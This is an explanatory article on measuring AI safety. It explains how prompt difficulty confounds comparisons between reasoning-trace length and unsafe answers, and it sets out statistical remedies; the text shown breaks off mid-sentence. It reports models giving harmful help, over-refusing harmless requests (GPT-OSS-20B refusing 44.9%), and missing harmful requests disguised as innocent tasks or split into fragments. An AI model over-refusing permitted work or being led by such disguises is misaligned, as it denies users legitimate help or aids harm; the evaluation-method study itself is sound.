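# Separating reasoning length from prompt difficulty when comparing the safety of AI answers

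## Reasoning traces, safety scores and the problem of comparing different prompts

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. The working can run from a few lines to many pages. Developers also train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help stealing an identity, and researchers have asked whether longer working makes the refusals more reliable. An obvious test is to collect many answers, split them by whether the working was long or short, and count the unsafe answers in each group.

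Long and short reasoning traces usually come from different requests. A model may quickly refuse a blunt request for bomb instructions but write pages of reasoning about an ambiguous request that could be innocent or harmful. If models also give unsafe answers to ambiguous requests more often, long reasoning will appear to make answers less safe even when it has no effect or makes them safer.

### From prompt to answer

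Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary chat model responds directly to the user's prompt, so any refusal has to come in the first few words. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how a reasoning model first generates a *reasoning trace*, also called its chain of thought, which special markers separate from the final answer. The model generates the trace token by token, as it does the answer, and the answer depends on both the prompt and the trace.

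According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, a model typically uses its trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop what fails. When the request looks harmful, the model may also discuss whether to help at all. In an example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B received a request for fentanyl laboratory equipment. In its trace, the model labelled the request as disallowed and cited a policy on illicit behaviour.

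The length of a trace is the number of tokens between the markers. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) count it this way in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, and this is enough for open-weight models. Measuring it for commercial models takes more care because the companies withhold the raw trace. OpenAI hides it entirely but reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, and says this usually ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the complexity of the problem. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the true token count is in a separate field, so counting the summary's words would not give the length of the trace.

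A trace that the model ends by itself has a *natural length*. An experimenter can also set a *thinking budget*, the amount of reasoning requested or permitted. One form of budget is an effort setting, which runs from low to max on Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic describes this setting as soft guidance with no guaranteed token count. The other form is a token cap, which is a hard limit. The interface for the newest Claude models no longer accepts a cap on the thinking alone, only one that covers the trace and answer together. A trace has a forced length if a cap cuts it short or an experimenter prolongs it past its natural end, and forced lengths belong in a separate column from natural ones.

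Caps can also distort the safety score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with thinking switched on and a cap of 256 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. The traces used up all 256 tokens, the mean answer length was zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. In a safety test, the same fault would probably make the model look safer than it is, since an empty answer contains no harmful help and a careless script would count it as safe. Long traces reach the cap and short ones don't, so the error would bias a comparison between them. Verma recommends counting reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens, and reporting the cap along with the share of outputs that reached it. Yamaguchi and colleagues exclude unfinished traces, which removes the empty answers but also some of the longest traces.

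Two runs of the same prompt rarely produce the same trace, because at each step the model assigns a probability to every candidate token and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A small early difference can then change the rest of the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a prompt asking for instruction in identity theft by supplying different opening sentences for the trace and having the model complete each one 15 times. On a compliance scale from 0 to 1, the answers scored 0.98 when the trace began with the model "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0.00 when it began by noting that "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft".

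Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token, reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. When two tokens are almost equally probable, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which one is picked. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that even at temperature zero, changing the system configuration could alter response length by up to 9,000 tokens. Safety decisions also vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed for each prompt. Responses were labelled as refusal, partial help or full compliance, and the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. At temperature zero the figure was still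 5% to 12%, though some of those changes came from the grader rather than the model.

### How researchers score the answers

To score safety, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests and pass each answer to a grader, usually another language model or a classifier built for the purpose. The *unsafe rate*, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of these answers that the grader judges to give harmful help. Ri and colleagues assign yes-or-no labels by a vote among four classifiers, recording a refusal when at least three agree. Yamaguchi and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which gives a continuous score based on whether the model refused and, if it didn't, how specific and convincing its help was.

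Graders make a fair number of mistakes. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four automatic graders with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. A search for stock refusal phrases matched the human label 70.2% of the time, while Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, did best at 88.2%. The choice of grader also affected Larsen's results. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts changed label under one judge and 27.3% under another.

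If errors of this size were equally common in grading answers after long and short traces, they would mostly make differences harder to detect. That assumption is doubtful, particularly if the grader reads the trace along with the answer. A trace can contain harmful material even when the answer is a refusal. When Jiang and colleagues graded the two parts separately for the DeepSeek-R1 family of models, 22.4% of responses on one benchmark had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. A long trace has more room for such material, so a grader that reads it is more likely to score the response as unsafe even when the answer is safe. Ri and colleagues and Yamaguchi and colleagues grade only the final answer, which seems the right choice for this question.

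A model that refuses every request has an unsafe rate of zero, so researchers also send harmless requests, often ones that sound alarming, and report the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Ri and colleagues measured both rates on 2,500 harmful prompts, chosen to be hard, and 2,885 harmless ones. Qwen3-8B had an unsafe rate of 86.9% and an over-refusal rate of 6.0%. GPT-OSS-20B had a much lower unsafe rate, 26.5%, but it refused 44.9% of the harmless requests.

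Both rates matter just as much when the amount of reasoning changes. Ri and colleagues also ran each prompt 32 times with thinking on and 32 times with it off, and compared the majority labels. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label. Where labels changed, no model improved on both rates. Three of the four models moved towards complying more with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusing more. A researcher who looked only at harmful prompts would have concluded that thinking makes GPT-OSS-20B safer, but it is more accurate to say that thinking makes it refuse more.

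### The causal question

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer after a reasoning trace of 300 tokens. A developer wants to know whether the model would have answered the same prompt more safely if it had reasoned longer. Finding out requires comparing two possible answers to that prompt, and a single run produces only one of them.

An ordinary evaluation measures something else, namely how often answers were unsafe among the prompts that happened to draw long traces, compared with the prompts that happened to draw short ones. This is a *pooled comparison*, since it mixes traces from different prompts, and it yields an association. When Jiang and colleagues report that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones, they are reporting an association of this sort. In the notation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), the pooled comparison gives

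P(unsafe | long) − P(unsafe | short),

while the developer's question is about

P(unsafe | do(long)) − P(unsafe | do(short)).

The "do" marks an intervention. Someone sets the length from outside, so that it no longer depends on the prompt.

The two quantities differ when there is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both trace length and answer safety and so creates an association between them. In the encyclopedia's example, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with a headache because drinking leads to both. The association disappears among people who drank the same amount.

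For reasoning models, the main suspected confounder is *prompt difficulty*, meaning how hard it is for a given model to reach the right safety decision on a prompt, whether because the request is ambiguous, disguised or complex. In the causal diagram, arrows run from prompt difficulty to both trace length and answer safety. A third arrow, from trace length to answer safety, represents the disputed effect, and the researcher wants to know its direction and size. A pooled comparison mixes this effect with the association that prompt difficulty creates between trace length and safety, and the pooled numbers alone cannot separate the two.

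Both arrows that leave difficulty have decent support. Developers describe longer reasoning on harder tasks as intended behaviour. OpenAI states that its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder on complex ones, and Anthropic notes that a simple factual question may get no thinking at all. These descriptions don't single out harmful requests, so they make the arrow from difficulty to length likely but don't measure it for safety prompts.

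Larsen found that prompts with higher compliance rates also gave less consistent labels. Requests touching on copyright, where what counts as harm is debatable, drew full compliance 45.9% of the time, and on average only 57% of a prompt's 20 answers shared the most common label. For requests about self-harm, the average was 99%. This contrast is rough, because Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and only 15 were about self-harm, but it is consistent with a correlation between ambiguity and unsafe answers.

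Prompt difficulty is a confounder because it is there before the trace begins. Whether the model spots a disguised purpose, by contrast, is determined during the trace. Longer reasoning might make answers safer by making that discovery more likely, so a researcher who compared only traces in which the model made the discovery could remove part of the effect under study. Researchers cannot distinguish these two situations from the statistics alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. They also have to know, or assume, which factors cause which.

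### A worked reversal

In this invented example, a researcher collects 2,000 answers to harmful requests from one model. Half respond to clear requests, which state their harmful purpose openly, and half to ambiguous ones, which could pass for innocent. The model ends every reasoning trace by itself, and the researcher calls a trace long if it exceeds a fixed number of tokens.

| Requests | Traces | Answers | Unsafe answers | Unsafe rate |
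| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Short | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Clear | Long | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Ambiguous | Short | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Ambiguous | Long | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| All | Short | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |
| All | Long | 1,000 | 362 | 36.2% |

Among both clear and ambiguous requests, answers are safer after long traces than after short ones. For clear requests, the unsafe rate is 2% after long traces and 5% after short ones; for ambiguous requests, the rates are 40% and 50%. In the bottom two rows, which combine both kinds of request, the unsafe rate for long traces is almost four times that for short traces. A developer who looked only at those rows might well conclude that the model should think less.

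Each pooled rate is a weighted average, and the difference in weights makes the comparison misleading. Of the long traces, 10% come from clear requests and 90% from ambiguous ones, so their pooled rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.2%. For the short traces the shares are reversed, so the pooled rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. The pooled comparison is therefore mostly between long traces from ambiguous requests and short traces from clear ones.

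The repair is to give both groups the same mix. With equal shares of clear and ambiguous requests, long traces have an unsafe rate of 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%, and short traces have 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 50% = 27.5%. The apparent penalty of 26.7 percentage points for long traces turns into an advantage of 6.5 points. In general form, with k standing for the kind of request,

P(unsafe | do(long)) = Σₖ P(unsafe | long, k) × P(k).

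This formula gives the causal effect only if the kind of request is the sole confounder. Some requests labeled "ambiguous" are more ambiguous than others, and if those also tend to produce the longest traces, some confounding remains after reweighting. The result also depends on the mix of requests. If 95% of the harmful requests that a deployed model receives were clear, the rates would be 3.9% for long traces and 7.25% for short ones, and the advantage of long traces would shrink to about 3 points.

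The reversal is an instance of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association in a population disappears or flips when the population is split into groups. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper, though Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had described it around 1900. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (2013) illustrates it with stylised admission figures for Berkeley's graduate school. Overall, the school admits 84% of the men and 78% of the women, yet each of its two faculties admits a higher percentage of women than of men. Three times as many women as men had applied to the stricter faculty.

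Complete reversals may be rare. Simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites put the chance at no more than about 3% for tables of counts drawn at random. That figure may not apply to reasoning models, which tend to spend more tokens on harder prompts and so push the groups out of balance in a consistent direction. Confounding can also mislead badly without reversing anything. If trace length had no effect in the invented example, and the unsafe rates were 5% on clear requests and 45% on ambiguous ones, the pooled rates would be 41% for long traces and 9% for short ones. The mix of prompts would produce the entire 32-point gap.

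Two recent studies encountered the paradox in real reasoning traces, though neither measured safety. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examined how often an error in a trace carries through to the answer. Overall, early errors carried through 33.5% of the time, middle ones 27.4% and late ones 22.5%. But when three or four steps remained after the error, late errors carried through most often, at 30.6%. Difficulty also explains this reversal, because the late errors in that group came disproportionately from short traces on a harder set of tasks, where errors carry through more often anyway.

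*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) examined whether a model's confidence in its answer correlates with how much the answer depends on the reasoning trace. The average absolute correlation was 0.47 across languages but only 0.06 within a single language. A researcher who pooled the languages would therefore have seen a relationship that hardly exists among questions in the same language.

Researchers can control for differences between prompts in three main ways. They can sample the same prompt many times and compare its longer traces with its shorter ones, as *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did for accuracy, with 16 traces per question. They can also use matching, which compares long and short traces only among prompts with similar measured features, such as harm category and ambiguity. Finally, they can run the same prompts at several thinking budgets and record the rate of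 unsafe answers at each, so that the amount of reasoning requested doesn't depend on the prompt.

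## Why long traces and unsafe answers tend to come from the same prompts

Three studies of response length and safety seem to contradict one another, mostly because the researchers counted different things and pooled different responses. Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses were longer than safe ones. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, concluded that longer, well-structured responses can modestly help. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, measured longer responses to benign prompts than to harmful ones. None of these findings comes from comparing long and short reasoning traces for the same prompt.

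### What the raw comparisons counted

Jiang and colleagues collected responses to the 310 policy-violating requests in StrongREJECT and to a sample of 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, for which a language model rewrote harmful requests using tactics learned from real users. Their histograms show that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones, and a few were extremely long. They don't report the average difference in length or which of their dozen or so models produced the responses.

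They define a response as the trace plus the answer, which makes the result hard to interpret. A refusal can take two sentences while harmful help can run to a page, so unsafe responses would be longer even if every trace had the same length. The safety label also applies to the whole response, so a response that ends in a refusal can be labeled unsafe because of harmful material in its trace. The histograms are decent evidence that complying takes more tokens than refusing, but they provide little evidence about whether longer reasoning leads to unsafe answers.

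Gao and colleagues ran 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful queries, balanced across six categories of harm and three levels of risk. They scored each response for "response complexity", which for T tokens and S sentences is

√(T × T/S).

The score rises with total length and with average sentence length, so a response half as long with sentences twice as long gets the same score. Complexity correlated at −0.53 with how risky the answers were and at −0.59 with "risk density", the share of tokens in the trace that supply harmful content.

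These correlations compare models rather than prompts. Recomputing them from the 19 model averages that Gao and colleagues publish gives the same two figures. Part of the pattern is a difference between model families. The five Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters have complexity scores of 46 to 50 and answer-risk scores of 3 to 11, both on scales normalised to 100. The six smaller DeepSeek-R1 models score 44 to 45 on complexity and 41 to 68 on risk. Alibaba and DeepSeek trained their models differently, which could easily produce the correlation even if length had no effect. Risk density has a further problem. Its denominator is trace length, so adding harmless padding to a trace lowers the density even if all the harmful content stays.

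The lengths that Lee and colleagues report are for training data. To get models to produce their own examples of safe reasoning, they put an instruction before each harmful prompt saying that it was harmful and that the model should refuse. Benign prompts had no such instruction. A safety classifier then removed the responses it judged unsafe, which made up between 0.2% and 12.9% of responses to harmful prompts, depending on the model. The remaining responses were mostly refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to benign ones, and the helpful answers were longer in every model. Lee and colleagues attribute this to more detailed reasoning traces, but they report lengths only for whole responses. Since the filter had removed the unsafe responses, the comparison can't show whether those were long or short. It does agree with the simplest reading of Jiang and colleagues' histograms, that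 helping takes more tokens than refusing.

### Why ambiguous requests draw longer traces

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) counted traces and answers separately. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to reason about safety before answering, then ran it on Sorry-Bench, a benchmark that sorts harmful prompts into four broad groups.

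| Sorry-Bench group | Mean trace (tokens) | Mean answer (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech generation | 290 | 165 |
| Assistance with crimes or torts | 306 | 249 |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 457 | 609 |

The traces were 58% longer for unqualified advice than for hate speech, and the answers were 3.7 times as long. Whole responses differed by about 610 tokens between these two groups, and the traces account for only 167 of those tokens. Counting whole responses, as Jiang and colleagues did, would therefore mostly have measured the difference in answer length here.

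Kim and colleagues attribute the longer traces to ambiguity. When a request is plainly hateful, the model only has to recognise it and refuse. One such prompt drew a response of 245 tokens in total, while a request for advice on removing a car's driver-assistance system drew 593. The trace for the car request covered the law, whether the job needed a professional, the system's safety function, and innocent motives such as customising the car. With an ambiguous request, the model has to consider several possible purposes, check each against policy, and perhaps look for a partial answer acceptable under all of them.

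This explanation is plausible, but the four groups differ in more than ambiguity. Questions that call for professional advice also need more subject knowledge, and many allow a long, legitimate answer that the model may plan in its trace. Kim and colleagues don't report unsafe rates for the four groups, so their figures are evidence that the prompt affects trace length, but not that it affects safety.

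The size of the gap probably depends on training as well. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, response length fell sharply and the model began refusing harmless requests. Mixing in more harmless prompts lengthened the reasoning. The model in the table had trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, including some harmless ones chosen because they look harmful. Another developer's model could show a much larger difference between clear and ambiguous requests, or almost none.

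### Why ambiguous requests also score as less safe

Some of the extra unsafe answers are real mistakes. An owner who has locked the key inside and a thief could both ask, "How do I get into a locked car without the key?" The model can't tell them apart, so it has to help both or refuse both. Longer reasoning doesn't reveal who is asking, which may be why OpenAI found in tests of its o1 model that more compute did not help on ambiguous misuse prompts.

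Benchmarks nevertheless give each prompt a single label. Helping with the question about the car counts as unsafe if the benchmark labels it harmful, and refusing counts as over-refusal if the benchmark labels it harmless. Kim and colleagues use "ambiguous" to describe harmless prompts. Their ambiguous training prompts come from OR-Bench, which used language models to rewrite harmful requests into benign ones that still look toxic. The mistake on such prompts is to refuse, which an unsafe rate doesn't count. Ambiguous requests raise the unsafe rate only when the benchmark labels them harmful, as with the copyright requests on which Larsen measured high compliance.

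Graders account for some of the rest. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders. It is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of human annotators. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. Giving credit for partial agreement raised the second figure only to 0.61.

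According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are generally poor at spotting safety problems in advice on regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Kim and colleagues' model also produced its longest traces on prompts in the unqualified advice group. If this pattern holds more widely, grading errors will be most common where traces are longest.

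Other evidence suggests that disagreement between graders is common. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Even a single judge model was inconsistent in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), giving the same label under three differently worded sets of instructions to only 75.1% of about 2.5 million outputs. Agreement was higher on plain compliance than on refusals or on answers that steer the user towards something safer. Steering is a natural response to an ambiguous request, so this could be another reason why answers to such requests are hard to grade.

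Machine graders may still be about as good as people. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two model judges with three human annotators on 80 examples and reports a correlation of 0.82 between judges and humans on final answers, against 0.78 between one human and another. A better grader may therefore not help much, because people disagree about whether some answers are unsafe. Tests of graders can easily leave out such cases. Jiang and colleagues started with 360 responses and discarded the 88 that their human labellers marked as "unsure", so their accuracy figures omit nearly a quarter of the responses, presumably the hardest ones.

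Disagreement by itself need not push the unsafe rate up. Suppose the true unsafe rate is u and the grader gives the wrong label with probability e, whichever label is right. The measured rate is then

u(1 − e) + (1 − u)e = u + e(1 − 2u).

Grading errors pull the measured rate of unsafe answers towards 50%. If the true rate is 10% for both clear and ambiguous requests, but the grader errs on 5% of the clear ones and 20% of the ambiguous ones, the measured rates are 14% and 26%. The ambiguous requests look almost twice as unsafe only because of the grader's errors. For a model that complies most of the time, errors lower the measured rate instead. A true rate of 86.9%, the figure Ri and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B on hard prompts, would come out at about 72% with a 20% error rate. So grader disagreement on ambiguous prompts exaggerates the danger of long traces for models that are fairly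 safe and understates it for models that are not.

### Ambiguity, disguise and technical complexity

A request can be hard because it is ambiguous, disguised or technically complex, and each of these affects trace length differently.

The wording of an ambiguous request doesn't make clear whether its purpose is harmful. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) rates this ambiguity on a five-point scale, where 1 means the wording makes a harmful purpose explicit and 5 means the request looks benign. According to the rating instructions, safety classifiers may judge prompts in the middle as either safe or unsafe. The locked-car question would probably score 3 or 4.

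A disguised request has a definite but hidden purpose. Suppose a homework assistant is meant to give hints but never answers, and a pupil asks it for a story in which a teacher reads the answers aloud. What the pupil wants is clear to anyone who notices the trick, so the only difficulty is noticing it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the effect of hiding a request, using 520 harmful requests. When a request appeared word for word, models handled it safely 100% of the time on average, and still 95% of the time when it was in a context of 64,000 tokens. Safety fell sharply when the models had to assemble the same request from scattered fragments.

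When a model misses the disguise on a malicious prompt, it reasons about what looks like an innocent task. If that task is easy, the trace will be short and the answer unsafe, the opposite of the pattern that ambiguity produces. If the disguise is an elaborate puzzle, the trace may be long because the model has to solve it. *HauntAttack* (2025) found that the relation between response length and harm in the DeepSeek-R1 family changed with the prompt set, and concluded that the important factor was whether the model had recognised the malicious intent.

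Technical complexity can make a request hard even when its purpose is obvious. Someone who asks whether the wiring in an old house can carry an induction cooker almost certainly just wants to cook. But checking whether an answer could start a fire requires reasoning about cable ratings and fuses, which takes tokens. Harmful requests can also be technical. On prompts about cybersecurity and privacy, Gao and colleagues found that models often identified the harmful intent and still gave the most practically usable answers of any category. Ambiguity and disguise can't explain those failures. Gao and colleagues attribute them to a bias towards helpfulness, which is strongest when the model is producing code or technical instructions.

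Technical requests also make it harder to tell whether long traces lead to unsafe answers or the reverse. Once a model has decided to help, it may use the trace to work out its answer, whereas a decision to refuse can end the trace early. Some of the association between long traces and unsafe answers would then come from the model's decision rather than from anything in the prompt.

### Trace length is a poor measure of difficulty

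The argument so far assumes that harder prompts draw longer traces. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption under unusually tight control, using mazes. Their evidence does not concern safety, but mazes, unlike safety prompts, have an exact difficulty value.

Researchers trained a language model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, all generated with Wilson's algorithm. Each training example included a trace of every step that A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, took to solve the maze. The researchers used the number of steps to measure difficulty. On new mazes of the same type, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces were visibly longer when A\* needed more steps.

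The relationship weakened on mazes from other generators and disappeared for at least two types. On grids with no walls, where a solver only has to walk from start to goal, the model produced a valid path for 5 of 100. On some of the easiest of these grids, it reached the 32,000-token limit without giving an answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends much more on how far a problem is from the training data than on how much computation it requires.

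It's unclear how far this carries over to commercial reasoning models. Those models are much larger and learn from varied text, and their developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, while the maze model only learned to imitate an algorithm's traces. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that training can teach a model to vary its reasoning with the type of request. Still, the maze result is a good reason not to assume that a long trace means a hard problem.

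Confounding remains plausible despite this result. Palod and colleagues measured the complexity of the maze itself, but confounding depends on how difficult a prompt is for a particular model, and an empty grid was evidently very hard for this one. The model produced long traces and wrong answers on the same problems because those problems were unfamiliar. Safety prompts can be unfamiliar too, and a request unlike anything in a model's safety training might draw both a long, wandering trace and an unsafe answer, even if a person would find the request clear.

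Unfamiliarity of this kind is harder to control for than ambiguity. A human rater can judge whether a request has an innocent reading, but usually can't tell how close it is to a company's private training data. Researchers also can't use trace length as a measure of difficulty, because they want to estimate the effect of length, and holding it fixed would leave them nothing to compare.

### How the mix of prompts sets the direction of the bias

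In the worked reversal, the mix of clear and ambiguous requests made long traces look dangerous. A different mix can make them look protective. Suppose that trace length has no effect at all on safety, and that a model behaves as follows on three kinds of harmful request:

- On clear requests, 10% of traces are long and 5% of answers are unsafe.
- On ambiguous requests, 90% of traces are long and 40% of answers are unsafe.
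- On disguised requests, 10% of traces are long, because the model usually takes the request for an easy innocent task, and 80% of answers are unsafe.

These invented figures give the following pooled results for three benchmarks of 1,000 prompts each.

| Prompts in the benchmark | Unsafe rate, long traces | Unsafe rate, short traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 clear, 500 ambiguous | 36.5% | 8.5% |
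| 500 disguised, 500 ambiguous | 44% | 76% |
| 270 clear, 230 disguised, 500 ambiguous | 40% | 40% |

The same model appears to become 28 points less safe with long traces on one benchmark and 32 points safer on another. On the benchmark with all three kinds of request, the two biases cancel, so the pooled comparison happens to show correctly that length has no effect. A researcher couldn't tell from the pooled numbers which of these situations applied. A null result is therefore no more trustworthy than a large difference, unless the researcher knows what kinds of prompt the benchmark contains and how the model responds to each.

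Harmless prompts can also shift the result. A helpful answer to a harmless request counts as safe, and Lee and colleagues' data suggest that responses to such requests run longer than refusals. If the reasoning traces for these responses are also longer, adding harmless prompts to a pooled comparison of safe and unsafe answers puts more safe answers in the long-trace group and makes long traces look safer. Keeping the unsafe rate and the over-refusal rate separate avoids this error.

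The direction of the link between trace length and safety can even differ between two models on the same prompts. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model that Jiang and colleagues tested gave unsafe responses to 80.8% of the StrongREJECT prompts and 51.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts. For the full-size R1, the order was reversed, with 15.3% on StrongREJECT and 37.2% on WildJailbreak. Jiang and colleagues don't report trace lengths for each set. But if the WildJailbreak prompts, with their added tactics, drew longer traces from both models, pooling the two sets would make long reasoning look safer in the small model and more dangerous in the large one, even if length had no effect on safety in either.

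## Comparing repeated samples of the same prompt

When every trace in a comparison comes from the same prompt, the mix of prompts can't bias the result. The request's ambiguity, its subject and its distance from the model's training data stay constant, as do any features of the prompt that nobody has measured, so none of them can explain why longer traces end in more or fewer unsafe answers.

Such a *within-prompt comparison* is possible because repeated runs of the same prompt differ in trace length and sometimes in the decision. However, a prompt whose answers are all safe or all unsafe provides no evidence about how length relates to safety. Most prompts are of this kind on the benchmarks for which researchers have published counts.

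### Drawing and labelling the traces

The researcher fixes everything that affects the output except chance: the model version, the prompt, any system prompt, the chat template (the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's) and the sampling settings. They then send the prompt k times, each time in a fresh conversation, and let each trace end on its own. For each trace, they record the number of tokens and whether the answer was safe. They repeat this for every prompt in the benchmark, compare longer with shorter traces only within each prompt, and combine the results.

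Temperature can affect both trace length and the safety decision. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, five runs at temperature 0 gave conflicting labels on 5.1% of prompts, and five runs at temperature 1 did so on 23.6%. If higher temperatures also lengthened the traces, mixing temperatures would confound the comparison within each prompt. The simplest solution is to use a single temperature. A researcher who wants several can treat each combination of prompt and temperature as a separate prompt.

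The safety grader should see the request and the final answer but not the trace, its length or the other answers to that prompt. It should also be consistent. One of Larsen's graders, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature, so its labels were partly random. It gave mixed labels on 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B had returned exactly the same text five times. Such errors matter little in a pooled comparison, but within a prompt they can create a difference in outcome between identical answers. Running the grader at temperature 0 and grading identical texts only once removes much of the problem.

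### A separate baseline for each prompt

The standard way to combine the prompts is a logistic regression with *prompt fixed effects*:

logit P(unsafeᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + b × lengthᵢⱼ.

Here i is the prompt, j is one of its traces, and the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Each prompt has its own baseline, aᵢ, which is higher for prompts that get unsafe answers more often. The baselines account for everything constant about a prompt, so b reflects only differences between traces of the same prompt. If length is in hundreds of tokens and b is −0.1, each additional 100 tokens multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9.

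A simpler version doesn't use logits. The researcher codes each answer as 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe, then subtracts the prompt's average trace length from each trace's length and the prompt's unsafe rate from each answer's code. Suppose a prompt's traces average 800 tokens and 30% of its answers are unsafe. A 1,000-token trace with an unsafe answer becomes +200 tokens and +0.7, and a 700-token trace with a safe answer becomes −100 tokens and −0.3. The researcher then fits one straight line to the deviations from all the prompts. Its slope gives the change in the unsafe rate per token, which is easier to interpret than a change in log odds.

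For a straight-line model, subtracting the averages gives the same slope as fitting a separate baseline for every prompt. Beck (2018) points out in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect* that this equivalence fails for the logistic model. The two models also treat uniform prompts differently. If all k answers to a prompt are safe, the logistic model fits them perfectly by pushing aᵢ towards minus infinity, whatever the value of b, so the prompt drops out of the estimate. The straight-line model keeps the prompt, with a slope of exactly zero.

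### When each prompt has only a few traces

Ordinary logistic regression exaggerates b when each baseline is estimated from only a few answers. In the extreme case, each prompt has one short and one long trace, and only prompts with one safe and one unsafe answer affect the estimate of b. If the short trace is the unsafe one in 80% of these prompts, the odds ratio of an unsafe answer for long against short traces should be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A regression that estimates every baseline returns the square of that, about 0.06. More prompts don't help, since each one adds another poorly estimated baseline. Beck traces this problem to a 1948 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott.

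*Conditional logistic regression*, which Gary Chamberlain proposed in 1980, avoids estimating the baselines. It takes the number of unsafe answers to each prompt as given and considers only which traces they followed. With one unsafe answer among k traces, the probability that it follows trace j is

exp(b × lengthⱼ) / Σₘ exp(b × lengthₘ),

where the sum runs over all k traces. The baseline aᵢ would multiply the top and bottom by the same amount, so it cancels. Suppose three traces have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and each additional 100 tokens halves the odds of an unsafe answer. The single unsafe answer then follows the shortest trace with probability 57%, the middle one with 29% and the longest with 14%. The regression chooses the b that best predicts where the unsafe answers fell across all prompts. With several unsafe answers per prompt, the sum runs over every possible set of that many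 traces.

Beck cites simulations in which ordinary fixed-effects regression is nearly unbiased once each group has about 20 observations, and prefers it for groups at least that large. A safety researcher with 8 or 10 traces per prompt should therefore use the conditional model, and one with 50 can use either. The conditional model doesn't estimate a prompt's baseline, so it can't convert an odds ratio into percentage points.

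### How a random intercept lets prompt differences back in

Many researchers would instead fit a *random-intercept model*. It also gives each prompt a baseline, but it treats the baselines as random draws from a bell curve and assumes they are unrelated to trace length, which is in doubt here. If ambiguous prompts draw both longer traces and more unsafe answers, prompts with high baselines also have high average lengths. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients from different hospitals and call it confounding by cluster. *Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster* defines the term by exposures that differ between clusters.

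According to *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, the plain random-intercept model uses comparisons both within and between clusters (here, prompts) to estimate what it treats as one common effect. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) cites Yair Mundlak's 1978 result that a linear regression forcing the within-group and between-group slopes to be equal returns a weighted average of the two. In an invented example, the unsafe rate falls by 2 points per 100 tokens within prompts but rises by 6 points per 100 tokens between prompts. If the between-prompt slope gets a quarter of the weight, the combined slope is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6 = 0, which hides the benefit of longer traces. In a random-intercept model, the between-prompt slope gets more weight when each prompt has fewer traces.

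Mundlak's remedy is to add each prompt's mean length to the model:

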